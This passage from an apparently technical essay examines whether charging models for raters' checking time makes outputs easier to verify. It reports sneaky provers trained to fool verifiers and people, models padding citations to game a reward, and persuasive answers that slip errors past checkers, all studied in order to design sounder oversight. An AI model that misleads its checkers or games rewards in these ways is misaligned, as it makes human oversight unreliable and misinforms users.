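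The researchers warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the pilot's results, because contractors saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice should have made people better at finding errors, in which case the later solutions were even more deceptive than they appeared. But if people got tired or bored, they might have missed more errors in later rounds even if those errors were no harder to find. Showing the rounds in random order would have separated these explanations.

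The same pilot was the only human test of another version of the reward, in which the prover had no roles and only tried to earn a high verifier score. The verifiers generally became harder to fool, but the contractors became no better at judging the solutions. A reward that makes work easier for a small model to check may therefore not make it easier for a person to check, although the pilot's flaws weaken this evidence too.

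### How capable the verifier should be

The size of the verifier made a large difference. The researchers measured it by the computing power used for initial training, relative to the prover's:

| Verifier's computing power | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 of the prover's | Training was unstable, and the prover became weak and hard to follow |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Training worked, with similar results across the range |
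| Equal to the prover's | The prover solved problems well but was hard to follow, and the verifier became no harder to fool |

One prover trained with the smallest verifier filled its solution to the problem about Shawna's father with repeated statements that it would define useful concepts, then concluded that someone had paid 385 dollars. A verifier this weak may be unable to check even a clear solution, in which case the prover gains nothing by writing one.

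Kirchner and colleagues suspect that when the prover and verifier are equally capable, the sneaky prover can predict the verifier's mistakes too easily. A strong verifier may also be able to fill in missing steps itself, so the prover has less reason to write them out. A developer who used a leading model to predict human checking time could have the same problem, since an answer that is easy for that model to check may still be hard for a person.

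These limits are uncertain. The researchers tuned their settings mainly for a verifier 1/1,000 the size of the prover, and say other settings might have worked better for the smallest and largest verifiers. The human judgments of solutions from the equal-sized pair also came from the flawed pilot.

Within the range of sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack each verifier, using three different rewards. After the first round of training, none could fool a verifier 1/100 the size of the prover within the 8,000 steps allowed. Two of the three could still fool a verifier 1/1,000 the size until the fifth round.

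### The legibility tax

The prover trained to be checkable was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a loss called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) summarizes it as 60 percent accuracy compared with 80 percent. According to OpenAI's summary, the method achieved half of the improvement that came from training on correctness alone. Together, these figures imply that the original model solved roughly 40 percent of the problems.

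A 20-percentage-point loss in accuracy is hard to justify by saved time alone. Suppose, as in the earlier example with a budget, that a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and a minute of a rater's time is worth 0.0375. A prover that loses 0.20 per problem would have to save more than five minutes per check to offset the loss. The contractors spent at most 45 seconds on each solution, so the trade would have to be justified by catching serious errors.

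Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated the legibility tax. The prover had to use a single text both to work out its solution and to explain it to the verifier. Pressure to make the explanation clear may have kept it from working in the way that suited it best. The researchers could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but easier to read, although they had no principled way to choose when to stop.

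### Giving the rewriting to a second model

One way to avoid the tax is to let one model solve the problem and train another to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues suggested this, and Kim and Lee tried it.

Kim and Lee first trained a solver only to get correct answers. They then froze it and trained a rewriter, which they call a translator, against a small verifier. In its faithful role, the rewriter had to present the solver's answer in a checkable form. In its sneaky role, it had to argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and it received the correct answer so that it could avoid it. The solver and rewriter had 7 billion parameters and the verifier had 1.5 billion.

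They tested each system on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with rewriter | 56.9% |
| Their version of the earlier method | 22.3% |

The rewriter, a second model, kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so the system stayed almost exactly as accurate as the solver. Kim and Lee ran no human study, so their results don't show whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

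One of Kim and Lee's examples gives some reason for doubt. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds of training, the faithful rewriter stated yesterday's 42 books, calculated 126 for today and gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition, 42 + 126. The sneaky rewriter wrote nearly the same thing but gave the answer as 126. Kim and Lee describe the faithful version as shorter and more direct, but the missing step would have shown a reader why the total was 168 and not 126. Most adults can do that addition themselves, but a missing step in a harder problem could take much longer to reconstruct.

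The low score of 22.3 percent doesn't measure what Kirchner and colleagues achieved, because Kim and Lee used much less capable models and a different training algorithm. They also gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, scaled the verifier's scores by their standard deviation, and stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. Separating the two jobs worked much better in Kim and Lee's setup, but the comparison doesn't show why.

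Kim and Lee name another possible cause of the gap. Their rewriter could read a complete solution before writing, while the prover in the earlier method could not reason privately before writing its proof. A prover that could reason first and then write a checkable proof might lose less accuracy, even if one model did both. Testing such a prover against the solver and rewriter would show whether a second model is necessary.

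If rewriting works for people, it would suit a charge for rater effort, because developers could leave the solver's reward alone and charge only the rewriter. The rewriter could then lower the charge only by changing how it presents an answer. But a faithful rewriter also has to present the solver's wrong answers, and the solver was wrong on 43 percent of the problems. Kim and Lee's reward penalized the rewriter for making those answers convincing, which is possible only when developers already know which answers are wrong.

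### Does easier checking have to cost accuracy?

A more recent experiment also suggests that the legibility tax is avoidable. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's written reasoning was enough to determine its answer. They removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o mini, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning's score, which they call sufficiency, was 1 if GPT-4o mini reached the same answer both times and 0 if it didn't.

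Researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. Sufficiency fell on 17 of them. On a task that involved flipping and cropping grids of numbers, for example, the model became more accurate but wrote vague plans instead of showing each new grid. However, sufficiency usually rose on puzzles where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

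The researchers then added the score to the reward:

reward = correctness + α × sufficiency

With α at 1, the reasoning became more sufficient, while accuracy stayed about the same as with the original reward. The new reward has the same additive form as the charge, but it adds a bonus for something that should make checking easier instead of subtracting the effort of checking. A model could cheat by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also scored the reasoning after removing any paraphrase of the question, and sufficiency still improved.

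The bonus is much less demanding than the prover-verifier game. A model can earn it with reasoning that skips steps or leads clearly to a wrong answer, and the training includes no sneaky model that tries to exploit it. The researchers also didn't ask people to check the reasoning. The result shows that a model can explain more without losing accuracy, but not that its reasoning can become sound and easy for people to check without a tradeoff.

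Yu and colleagues also found that a few good examples before reinforcement learning can greatly increase sufficiency. They chose eight puzzles on which the model's reasoning had been nearly useless to the other model. Without examples, sufficiency ended below 0.1. With 64 worked solutions from a stronger model, it reached about 0.65, and with 512 it reached about 0.75. Accuracy also rose. This supports showing a model examples of good support before charging it for the effort needed to check its outputs.

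Among existing models, the more accurate ones tend to produce reasoning that is slightly harder to follow. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models. They gave weaker models the first part of each piece and recorded how often they could finish the problem correctly. The correlation between a model's accuracy and the helpfulness of its reasoning was −0.39, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. But Kimi K2 Thinking, which had the third-highest accuracy, produced the most helpful reasoning. The researchers didn't train the models to be easy to follow, so the correlation can't show how much such training would reduce accuracy.

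These results are another reason not to use length as a stand-in for effort. One model averaged 686 tokens of reasoning and came seventh in helpfulness, while another averaged 5,716 tokens and came second. A weak model may benefit from thousands of extra tokens that would only slow a person down, so helping another model finish a problem is a different goal from reducing the time a rater needs.

### Limiting the length of citations

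For answers based on documents, developers could make checking easier by training models to cite only the sentences that matter. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, did this without human ratings or another model as judge. They scored a citation by how much the model's own statement depended on the text it cited:

score = log P(statement | cited sentences only) − log P(statement | everything except the cited sentences)

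Here P is the probability that the model would write the same statement after seeing only that text. As an invented example, suppose the probability is 0.20 given only the cited sentences and 0.02 given everything except them. The score is log(0.20 ÷ 0.02), or about 2.3. If the citation missed the key sentence, the probabilities might be 0.05 and 0.15, and the score about −1.1.

The score rewards citations that contain what the model needed to write the statement. It doesn't measure whether the source is right, and it doesn't penalize long citations. Adding sentences to a citation can easily raise the score, because a longer citation is more likely to include everything the statement depends on.

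Chuang and colleagues had a model with 8 billion parameters write ten possible citations for each statement and keep the one with the highest score. To prevent very long citations, they excluded any that came to more than 384 tokens, unless the citation was a single sentence. They then tried other limits, and also a rule that simply picked the longest citation:

| How they chose the citation | Average length in tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 |
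|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.5 | 77.9 | 60.8 | 64.1 |
| Longest | 139.8 | 73.6 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Highest score, limit of 256 tokens | 84.5 | 78.8 | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| Highest score, limit of 384 tokens | 93.4 | 81.0 | 67.2 | 68.8 |
| Highest score, limit of 512 tokens | 99.2 | 82.2 | 67.0 | 68.5 |
| Highest score, no limit | 121.9 | 79.3 | 67.9 | 68.1 |

The lengths are averages over five sets of questions. The other columns come from one set, whose questions require facts from several documents. Precision, recall and F1 mean the same as in the citation reward described earlier, but are given here out of 100.

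Choosing the longest citations made them 67 percent longer and less precise. Even so, F1 rose from 64.1 to 65.1, because the extra text sometimes included support that the original citation had missed. A reward based on F1, like the one Shao and colleagues used, would therefore be higher for these longer citations. The extra 56 tokens are about 42 words, which would take a person about 11 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. At λ = 0.0375 per minute, the charge would be about 0.007 per citation, compared with a gain in F1 of 0.01. If F1 captured a citation's whole value, this charge would be slightly too small to discourage the padding. But reading is only part of the effort, since a rater must also work out which cited sentences matter.

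The token limits had a modest effect. With a limit of 256 tokens, citations were about as long as the original model's but supported the statements better, so the improvement didn't depend on citing more text. With no limit, citations were about 30 percent longer than with the 384-token limit, and F1 was slightly lower.

Length became a bigger problem when Chuang and colleagues trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring citations. These were slightly longer on average than the ones they replaced, and the model learned to write longer citations instead of better ones. Average length rose to 152.9 tokens, precision fell to 62.9, and F1 fell to 60.5, below its starting value.

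The researchers added random nearby sentences to the original citation whenever it was shorter than the preferred one, so that the model could not tell the better citation by its length. After this change, citations averaged 105.7 tokens, precision was 82.3 and F1 was 71.5. The accuracy of the answers barely changed.

The correction worked with 2,000 training examples, but with 8,000, citations grew to an average of 195.2 tokens and F1 fell to 64.4, almost back to its starting value. Chuang and colleagues think the model drifted too far from the examples it was learning from. Balancing the lengths removed an incentive for longer citations without adding one for shorter citations. A penalty for each extra sentence would add that incentive, although the researchers didn't test one or time anyone checking the citations.

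## When checking gets faster but errors get through

A rater may finish a check quickly because good supporting evidence settled the question, or because the answer was so convincing that they stopped looking for errors. The recorded time is the same in both cases, so a charge based on it can reward a model for being persuasive.

Suppose a model can answer a question in two ways. One answer is honest and correct, and a rater needs three minutes to confirm it. The other is wrong and misleading, and the rater accepts it after one minute. The developers rely on the rater's verdict, so both answers have a value of 1. (These numbers are invented.)

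| Answer | Minutes to check | Reward at λ = 0 | Reward at λ = 0.0375 | Reward at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Misleading | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The answers receive equal rewards without the charge, but the misleading answer receives a higher reward once the charge is applied, and raising λ widens the gap. Standard GRPO magnifies small reward differences within a group of answers, so even a tiny λ could teach the model to prefer the misleading one.

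The misleading answer can earn more than the honest one without fooling every rater. Suppose raters who see through it also take one minute, and its value is then 0. Without the charge, it could never earn more on average than the honest answer. With the charge, it earns more if it fools over 92.5 percent of raters when λ is 0.0375, or over 80 percent when λ is 0.1. A higher charge therefore lets a misleading answer be less convincing and still earn more than the honest one.

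Lijo calculates how much a checker's misplaced trust costs. In his model, people check for longer when they expect more errors. Someone who thinks errors are m times rarer than they really are stops too soon and loses

κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

minutes overall, counting the later work that missed errors cause. Here κ is again the average time it takes to find an error. With κ at five minutes and m at 10, this person seems to save about 12 minutes per draft but actually loses 33.5. Someone who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only 7. The formula assumes that errors are common enough for both people to do some checking. A persuasive answer could do the same kind of damage by making errors seem unlikely.

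Persuasive explanations don't always make checking faster, though. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people used an AI's predictions to help make their own, such as whether a student would pass a class. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation, including when it was wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed. The extremely persuasive explanations, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, made people much slower to decide. A charge for time would discourage the extremely persuasive style, but not a calm explanation that people accept without much thought.

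### Faster checks with highlights

The highlights that saved time in *HoT* also led people to miss more errors. In that experiment, 63 students each checked ten AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, drawn from a pool in which half were wrong. One group saw colored highlights linking facts in the answer to facts in the question, and the other saw the same answers without highlights. Everyone had up to two minutes per answer.

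| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62.38 seconds | 47.26 seconds |
| Correct answers that people accepted | 78.82% | 84.48% |
| Wrong answers that people caught | 72.21% | 54.83% |

Highlights show which facts an answer used, and this may draw attention away from facts it left out. One question asked how many field goals a football player had kicked in the fourth quarter. The passage described three, but the AI left the last one unhighlighted and answered two. Some people accepted the answer.

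Part of the gap in catching errors may come from the scoring. When someone ran out of time, the researchers recorded a verdict of "incorrect", which counts as catching an error if the answer was wrong. The group without highlights was slower, so it probably ran out of time more often.

People's overall accuracy can hide this kind of harm. If an AI is right 90 percent of the time, these results imply that people would judge 81.5 percent of its answers correctly with highlights and 78.2 percent without. But they would also accept 4.5 wrong answers per hundred answers with highlights, compared with 2.8 without. Highlights raise people's overall accuracy whenever more than about three quarters of the AI's answers are correct.

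*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found the same pattern with AI advice that was right three quarters of the time. More detailed advice with explanations made people agree with the AI more often, but it didn't make them any better at telling good advice from bad. The share of correct responses rose from 61.8 to 66.9 percent, while the share of wrong advice that people overrode fell from 43.8 to 35.4 percent.

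### Passages compared with explanations

In the study by Irons and colleagues, the fastest form of support, the AI-written explanation, also made people miss the most wrong answers:

| Support | Seconds per answer | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
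| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% |

The estimates in the last column follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates if exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong, which was the researchers' average. The differences in overall accuracy could have been due to chance. Developers who looked only at time and overall accuracy might have chosen the explanations, even though people who read them missed more than half of the wrong answers.

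The researchers produced each explanation by asking a model to justify the answer, whether it was right or wrong, though the model sometimes argued that the answer was wrong instead. But the researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain its view, so people may have trusted the explanation as a second opinion. A model trained under the charge would also be justifying answers it had already given.

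The explanations reduced accuracy mainly on lists and summaries. On short factual answers, such as where a study took place, the kind of support made no clear difference to accuracy. By the same arithmetic, people who used the paragraphs accepted only about 84 percent of the correct answers, compared with 91 percent for people with the full article.

Asking raters whether they trusted the supporting material wouldn't have revealed the problem, because participants rated the explanations about as trustworthy as the paragraphs and the article. Their trust in the AI that had written the answers was higher with explanations, averaging 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 with the full article.

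Lijo proposes judging such trades by dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors that get through. For every hundred answers, explanations saved about 34 minutes compared with the full article and let through about ten more wrong answers. They are therefore worth using only if a missed error takes less than about 3.4 minutes to deal with later. For the highlights, with half the answers wrong, the limit is about 2.9 minutes.

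Better support can also help raters without saving much time. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people checked an AI's reasoning more accurately with interactive formats than with plain text. The fastest format took 57.9 seconds per question, compared with 64.7 for plain text, but that difference could have been due to chance. A charge based only on time would barely reflect the improved accuracy, which is the main benefit of such a format.

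### A balanced measure of catching errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure of whether a justification, meaning the reasoning or explanation an AI gives with its answer, helps raters judge the answer. Raters first judge answers without justifications. The researchers use those verdicts to sort the answers into four groups and then measure how accurately raters judge each group with the justifications:

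| Answer | Verdict without the justification | What a good justification does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accept | Leaves the rater's verdict unchanged |
| Correct | Reject | Shows the rater that the answer is correct |
| Wrong | Reject | Leaves the rater's verdict unchanged |
| Wrong | Accept | Exposes the error |

The balanced score is the average of the four accuracies. A rater who accepts everything gets 1 for both groups of correct answers and 0 for both groups of wrong ones, so they score 0.5 no matter how often the AI is right. Even a simpler version that weights correct and wrong answers equally changes the result for the highlights. People score 69.7 percent with them and 75.5 percent without them.

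The researchers tested 19 university students on 40 competition-level mathematics problems, ten from each group. Each student judged eight answers without justifications and eight others with them, using no calculator or scratch paper. Their accuracy was 0.836 without justifications and 0.809 with them, a difference of about four judgments out of at most 152 of each kind. The study gives no sign that justifications helped the students, but a difference this small doesn't show that they made the students worse.

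Zhu, Truong and colleagues used AI raters to test more models because human raters would have been too expensive at that scale. They compared two model families before and after preference training, which teaches a model to write answers that judges prefer. After this training, Tulu 3.1's accuracy on grade-school math rose from 65.9 to 82.2 percent, but its remaining errors were harder to catch. Of the wrong answers that raters would have accepted without a justification, they caught 71.7 percent when given one before the training and 60.2 percent after it. The researchers suspect that more fluent writing removed clues to the errors.

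On other tests, the balanced score fell on grade-school math for both model families but rose on the remaining three question sets, mainly because justifications helped raters more with correct answers they would otherwise have rejected. On all four sets, however, raters caught 2 to 6 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers they would have rejected without a justification. Developers should therefore look at each of the four accuracies as well as the average. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the writing, because the models also made fewer mistakes after training and the remaining ones may have been on harder questions.

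Making justifications easier to read didn't reliably help the AI raters. Rewriting them more concisely lowered the balanced score on grade-school math by 6 to 8 points for all three models tested, and a charge based on reading time would encourage that kind of rewriting. Adding new information worked better. On mathematics, comparing an answer with alternative answers and pointing out doubtful steps raised the score by 2 to 8 points. On factual questions, notes from a stronger model that had checked each claim raised it by 3 to 9 points.

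### Planting known errors

Developers can test whether faster checks still catch errors by mixing answers with known errors into raters' ordinary work and recording how many the raters find. At three minutes each, 200 such checks would take ten hours for each kind of support. Developers would also have to repeat the checks as training changes the model's answers.

The planted errors can't be too easy to spot. Zhu, Truong and colleagues included one answer with an obvious error to test attention, and all 19 students caught it, which shows that they were paying attention but not whether they would catch subtle errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29 percent of the ratings that were two points off and 55 percent of those that were four points off. *Auditing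 AI peer reviewers* (2026) likewise found that most AI reviewers of scientific papers caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. Developers who plant mostly easy errors will overestimate how many real errors their raters catch.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers, which together caught 93. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. People might miss different errors, but a test that only changes numbers and names wouldn't measure whether they notice omissions.

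Raters who take the task seriously can also fail a badly placed test. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) hid an attention test in the AI's explanations. Participants who missed it still took the task seriously, and many could probably solve the task with only a glance at the explanation. Putting a planted error in the claim that the rater has to judge makes more sense.

The model's own mistakes are probably the best test material. During training, developers can collect the model's wrong answers to questions with known answers, as *HoT* did with existing models. These mistakes become more persuasive as the model's writing does, unlike a fixed set of planted errors. But they come only from questions someone has already answered, and the model may make different mistakes on open questions.

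### Counting time only when the verdict is right

Developers could also count the time a rater takes only when the verdict is right. A one-minute check would then no longer count as a time saving if the rater accepted the misleading answer.

Timing only correct verdicts isn't enough by itself. Irons and colleagues did this, and verdicts were still fastest with the explanations. Most of the answers were correct, so people who accepted nearly everything were quick and usually right.

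Wrong verdicts must therefore add to the charge. Suppose developers add ten minutes for every wrong answer that a rater accepts. With the estimated catch rates above, the average charge per answer becomes roughly 95 seconds for the full article, 70 for the paragraphs and 130 for the explanations, which go from the lowest charge to the highest. Developers should also add something for each correct answer that a rater rejects, or raters who reject too many answers will make the support look better than it is.

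This method works only on answers that developers already know to be right or wrong, so an expert may have to settle harder questions first. It also counts lucky guesses. If half the answers are wrong, a rater who guesses in ten seconds will be right half the time, and those correct guesses will lower the average checking time.

### Requiring a minimum catch rate

Another safeguard is to give no discount for faster checks until raters using a given kind of support catch a minimum share of wrong answers. Until then, developers charge the time a check takes without that support. With a minimum of 70 percent, the retrieved paragraphs would qualify for the discount, but the explanations and highlights wouldn't. An answer with an explanation would therefore be charged 45.8 seconds, the same as one with the full article.

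Developers need to test raters on many wrong answers to apply the rule fairly. Suppose raters with some kind of support catch 75 percent of errors on average. They would fall below 70 percent by chance about one time in five in a test with 20 errors, but only about 4 percent of the time in a test with 200. Because a rater could catch every error by rejecting every answer, developers must also limit how many correct answers raters reject.

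A fixed minimum catch rate gives a model no reward for improvements that don't cross it, such as from 40 to 69 percent or from 71 to 95. The rate is also an average, so raters could do well overall while missing most errors on one subject. A model could then gain by misleading them on that subject.

### Slow checks by experts

Planted errors test only for problems that developers already know about. Developers can look for other problems by having experts recheck a random sample of answers without a time limit and without seeing the first verdict.

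Developers can also compare raters' times with the experts' times from these checks. Suppose raters' average time falls from three minutes to one during training, while experts still need three minutes to reach a reliable verdict. The raters are probably checking less carefully, so developers shouldn't reward the model for the two minutes saved.

The main drawback is the expert time required. Under Lijo's rule, developers need about 3/q checks in a row that find no errors to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below q. Showing that fewer than 1 percent of approved answers are wrong therefore takes about 300 clean checks, or 300 hours at an hour each. Even then, a problem that affects one answer in a thousand could easily be absent from the sample.

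Experts also make mistakes, as the specialists in *DeepFact* did on many of the hidden test claims. A persuasive explanation could mislead them like other raters, so at least some experts should work out the answer from the sources before reading the model's version. This takes even longer but gives them a better chance of noticing what the model left out.

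## How the charge can change what answers say

Even if raters never approved a wrong claim, the charge could change which claims a model makes. Raters judge what an answer contains, so a model can honestly lower its charge by choosing claims and sources that take less time to check.

### Four ways to lower the charge

Suppose a town has opened a bypass, and someone asks an AI whether it reduced traffic in the town center. Let λ be 0.0375 per minute, the price at which the synthesis and the quoted answer tied earlier. (The numbers in this example are invented, as are those in the other worked examples below.)

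The charge can lead the model to leave out claims that take a long time to check. Suppose someone asks whether a bypass reduced traffic in a town center. A rater can confirm from traffic counts in a minute that 20 percent fewer cars now enter the center. Checking whether the bypass caused the fall requires comparing the center with similar roads elsewhere, which takes 20 minutes and adds 0.75 to the charge. If the claim about the cause adds 0.50 to the answer's value, the model scores 0.25 higher by leaving it out, even though that leaves the question unanswered.

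The model can also quote sources when the reader needs a synthesis. Suppose two evaluations of the bypass disagree because only one of them counted weekend traffic. A rater can check a quotation from each in two minutes, but needs nine to check an explanation of why they disagree. Giving only the quotations lowers the charge by 0.26 and leaves the reader to work out the disagreement. Annotators in the study by Worledge and colleagues rated freer answers as more useful, so readers may lose a good deal when they get only quotations.

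The AI can also cite a source that is easier to check instead of the best one. The town's technical evaluation takes eight minutes to check, and a newspaper summary takes two. Both support the sentence, so the rater is right to approve either. But the summary leaves out the margin of error and the method, which a careful reader would want.

If developers charge for the average time per claim, the model can lower the charge by adding trivial claims. The two claims about traffic and its cause take 21 minutes to check, an average of 10.5 each, so the charge is 0.39. Eight more claims, such as the year the bypass opened, might take six seconds each. The average would then drop to about 2.2 minutes and the charge to 0.08, although the rater would spend longer on the answer. Charging for total time prevents this, but it increases the incentive to leave out the claim about the cause.

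### Why rewarding one task can harm another

Economists have studied a similar problem with pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

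In their model, the best bonus for a measured task depends on how that task interacts with the unmeasured ones. The bonus should be smaller if time spent on test skills makes it harder to teach creative thinking, and can be larger if teaching one makes it easier to teach the other.

A homeowner can easily measure whether a contractor finishes on time, but not how much attention the contractor pays to detail. Suppose the job is worthless without attention to detail, and working faster reduces that attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the homeowner should then pay a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time. They use this result to explain why such bonuses are rare in home remodeling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality.

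The charge works like a bonus for content that is easy to check. Let E be the amount of easily checked content in an answer and H the amount of content that is hard to check. Each extra unit changes the reward by

p_E = v_E − λc_E for easily checked content

p_H = v_H − λc_H for content that is hard to check

where v is the value raters give it and c is the minutes they need to check it. Content also takes up space and research effort. A simple formula for that cost is

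½E² + ½H² + γEH

where γ (gamma), which lies between −1 and 1, measures how much the two kinds of content compete. The model does best when one more unit of either kind would cost exactly as much as it earns:

H = (p_H − γp_E) / (1 − γ²)

E = (p_E − γp_H) / (1 − γ²)

These formulas apply as long as both amounts are positive. Suppose raters value both kinds equally, at 1 per unit, but need one minute to check a unit of easy content and ten to check a unit of hard content. A charge of 0.0375 per minute then has these effects:

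| How the two kinds interact | Hard content, before → after | Easy content, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (γ = 0.5) | 0.67 → 0.19 | 0.67 → 0.87 |
| They don't affect each other (γ = 0) | 1.00 → 0.63 | 1.00 → 0.96 |
| They help each other (γ = −0.5) | 2.00 → 1.48 | 2.00 → 1.70 |

When hard-to-check and easy-to-check content compete, for instance under a tight length limit, the answer loses 71 percent of its hard-to-check content and gains easy-to-check content. When work on one kind helps with the other, the answer loses only 26 percent of its hard-to-check content. This could happen if the data needed to show how much traffic fell also help to explain why. The shift is small when λ is low, when both kinds take about equally long to check, or when work on one helps with the other.

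Losing hard content is a sensible trade if v_H captures everything the content is worth to readers and λ is what a rater's minute is worth. It becomes a distortion when raters undervalue hard content, perhaps because they don't notice when it is missing. If they give it half its real value, the charge removes 75 percent of it in the middle row instead of 38 percent.

Raters could easily miss what an answer leaves out. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), all ten experts who judged AI answers about research papers found some that were incomplete. Experts found this especially worrying because a reader who doesn't know a paper can't tell that an answer has ignored an important part of it.

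The comparison with workers has limits. The theorem assumes that a contractor on a fixed wage does some careful work willingly. The nearest equivalent in a model is its behavior before this stage of training, which the usual penalty for drifting away helps preserve. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. Charging only a separate rewriter would follow that advice, provided the rewriter had to keep all the claims.

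Training on rewards that software can check also has side effects on things the rewards don't measure. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared models on factual questions. A general model with 32 billion parameters left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a related model trained for reasoning with reinforcement learning left 63. On questions both attempted, they were about equally accurate. But a related model trained only on worked examples left 76 unanswered, so reinforcement learning may not be the main cause of the difference. The comparison also concerns declining to answer, not leaving claims out of an answer.

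### What happened when models were rewarded for accuracy

The closest evidence on lost content comes from rewarding models for factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported. A model can score well on precision by saying less, as it can under the charge. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that an answer made up of one correct fact has the same precision as an answer made up of 50, and is much easier to produce.

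In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote ten answers to each question and was then trained to imitate the most precise one. Precision rose from 45.0 to 55.9 percent, but the average number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. An AI judge still preferred the new answers 51 percent of the time. Either the missing facts mattered little or the judge didn't notice their absence.

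Next, they used reinforcement learning with a reward that had three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + a × log(1 + F) + b × relevance

T is the number of claims and F the number that the evidence supports, so the first part is roughly precision. The second part rewards detail. Relevance is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights a and b set how much detail and relevance count:

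| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (b = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.01, b = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (a = 0.1, b = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

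This time, rewarding precision alone made the answers less relevant without shortening the list of facts. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. A charge averaged over claims would reward the same behavior. The 1 added to T is probably part of the reason the lists didn't get shorter, because it slightly favors longer answers. At 70 percent precision, an answer with ten claims earns 0.64 and one with 50 earns 0.69.

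Other researchers had trouble reproducing these gains. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each of five methods, including this one. They used only about a tenth of the original training for this method. Apart from one small gain and one misleading one, none of the five methods significantly improved on the model without this added training.

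The misleading gain came from a method whose training relied on short answers. When asked for a biography, its model usually gave a very brief reply, averaging 0.4 supported claims compared with 12.0 for the untrained model, yet it had the highest precision of all. Among the models that answered at length, about two fifths of answers contained true claims irrelevant to the question, which Amatya and colleagues call filler. The real share may be lower, because people agreed with only 55 percent of the AI judge's decisions to remove a claim as irrelevant.

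Shorter answers don't always contain less useful information, though. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a whole answer a reward of 1 if a search found nothing that contradicted it, and 0 otherwise. Training reduced the average number of claims in a model's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims it dropped were wrong or unsupported. Its score on a general test of helpfulness fell slightly, from 54.7 to 53.9. A model rewarded for the share of supported claims dropped to 42.2 on the same test, partly because it favored obvious or irrelevant statements.

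The good result depended on the penalty that keeps a model near its starting behavior. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened this penalty, the model earned its reward with answers too brief to be informative. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) notes that counting claims doesn't measure how informative they are, and that a model can become more accurate by being vague.

This experiment is only partly reassuring about the charge. Unlike a reward for correctness, which encourages a model to drop claims it has low confidence in, a charge for checking time encourages it to drop claims that are slow to verify, including true ones it has high confidence in.

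### How much quotations can support

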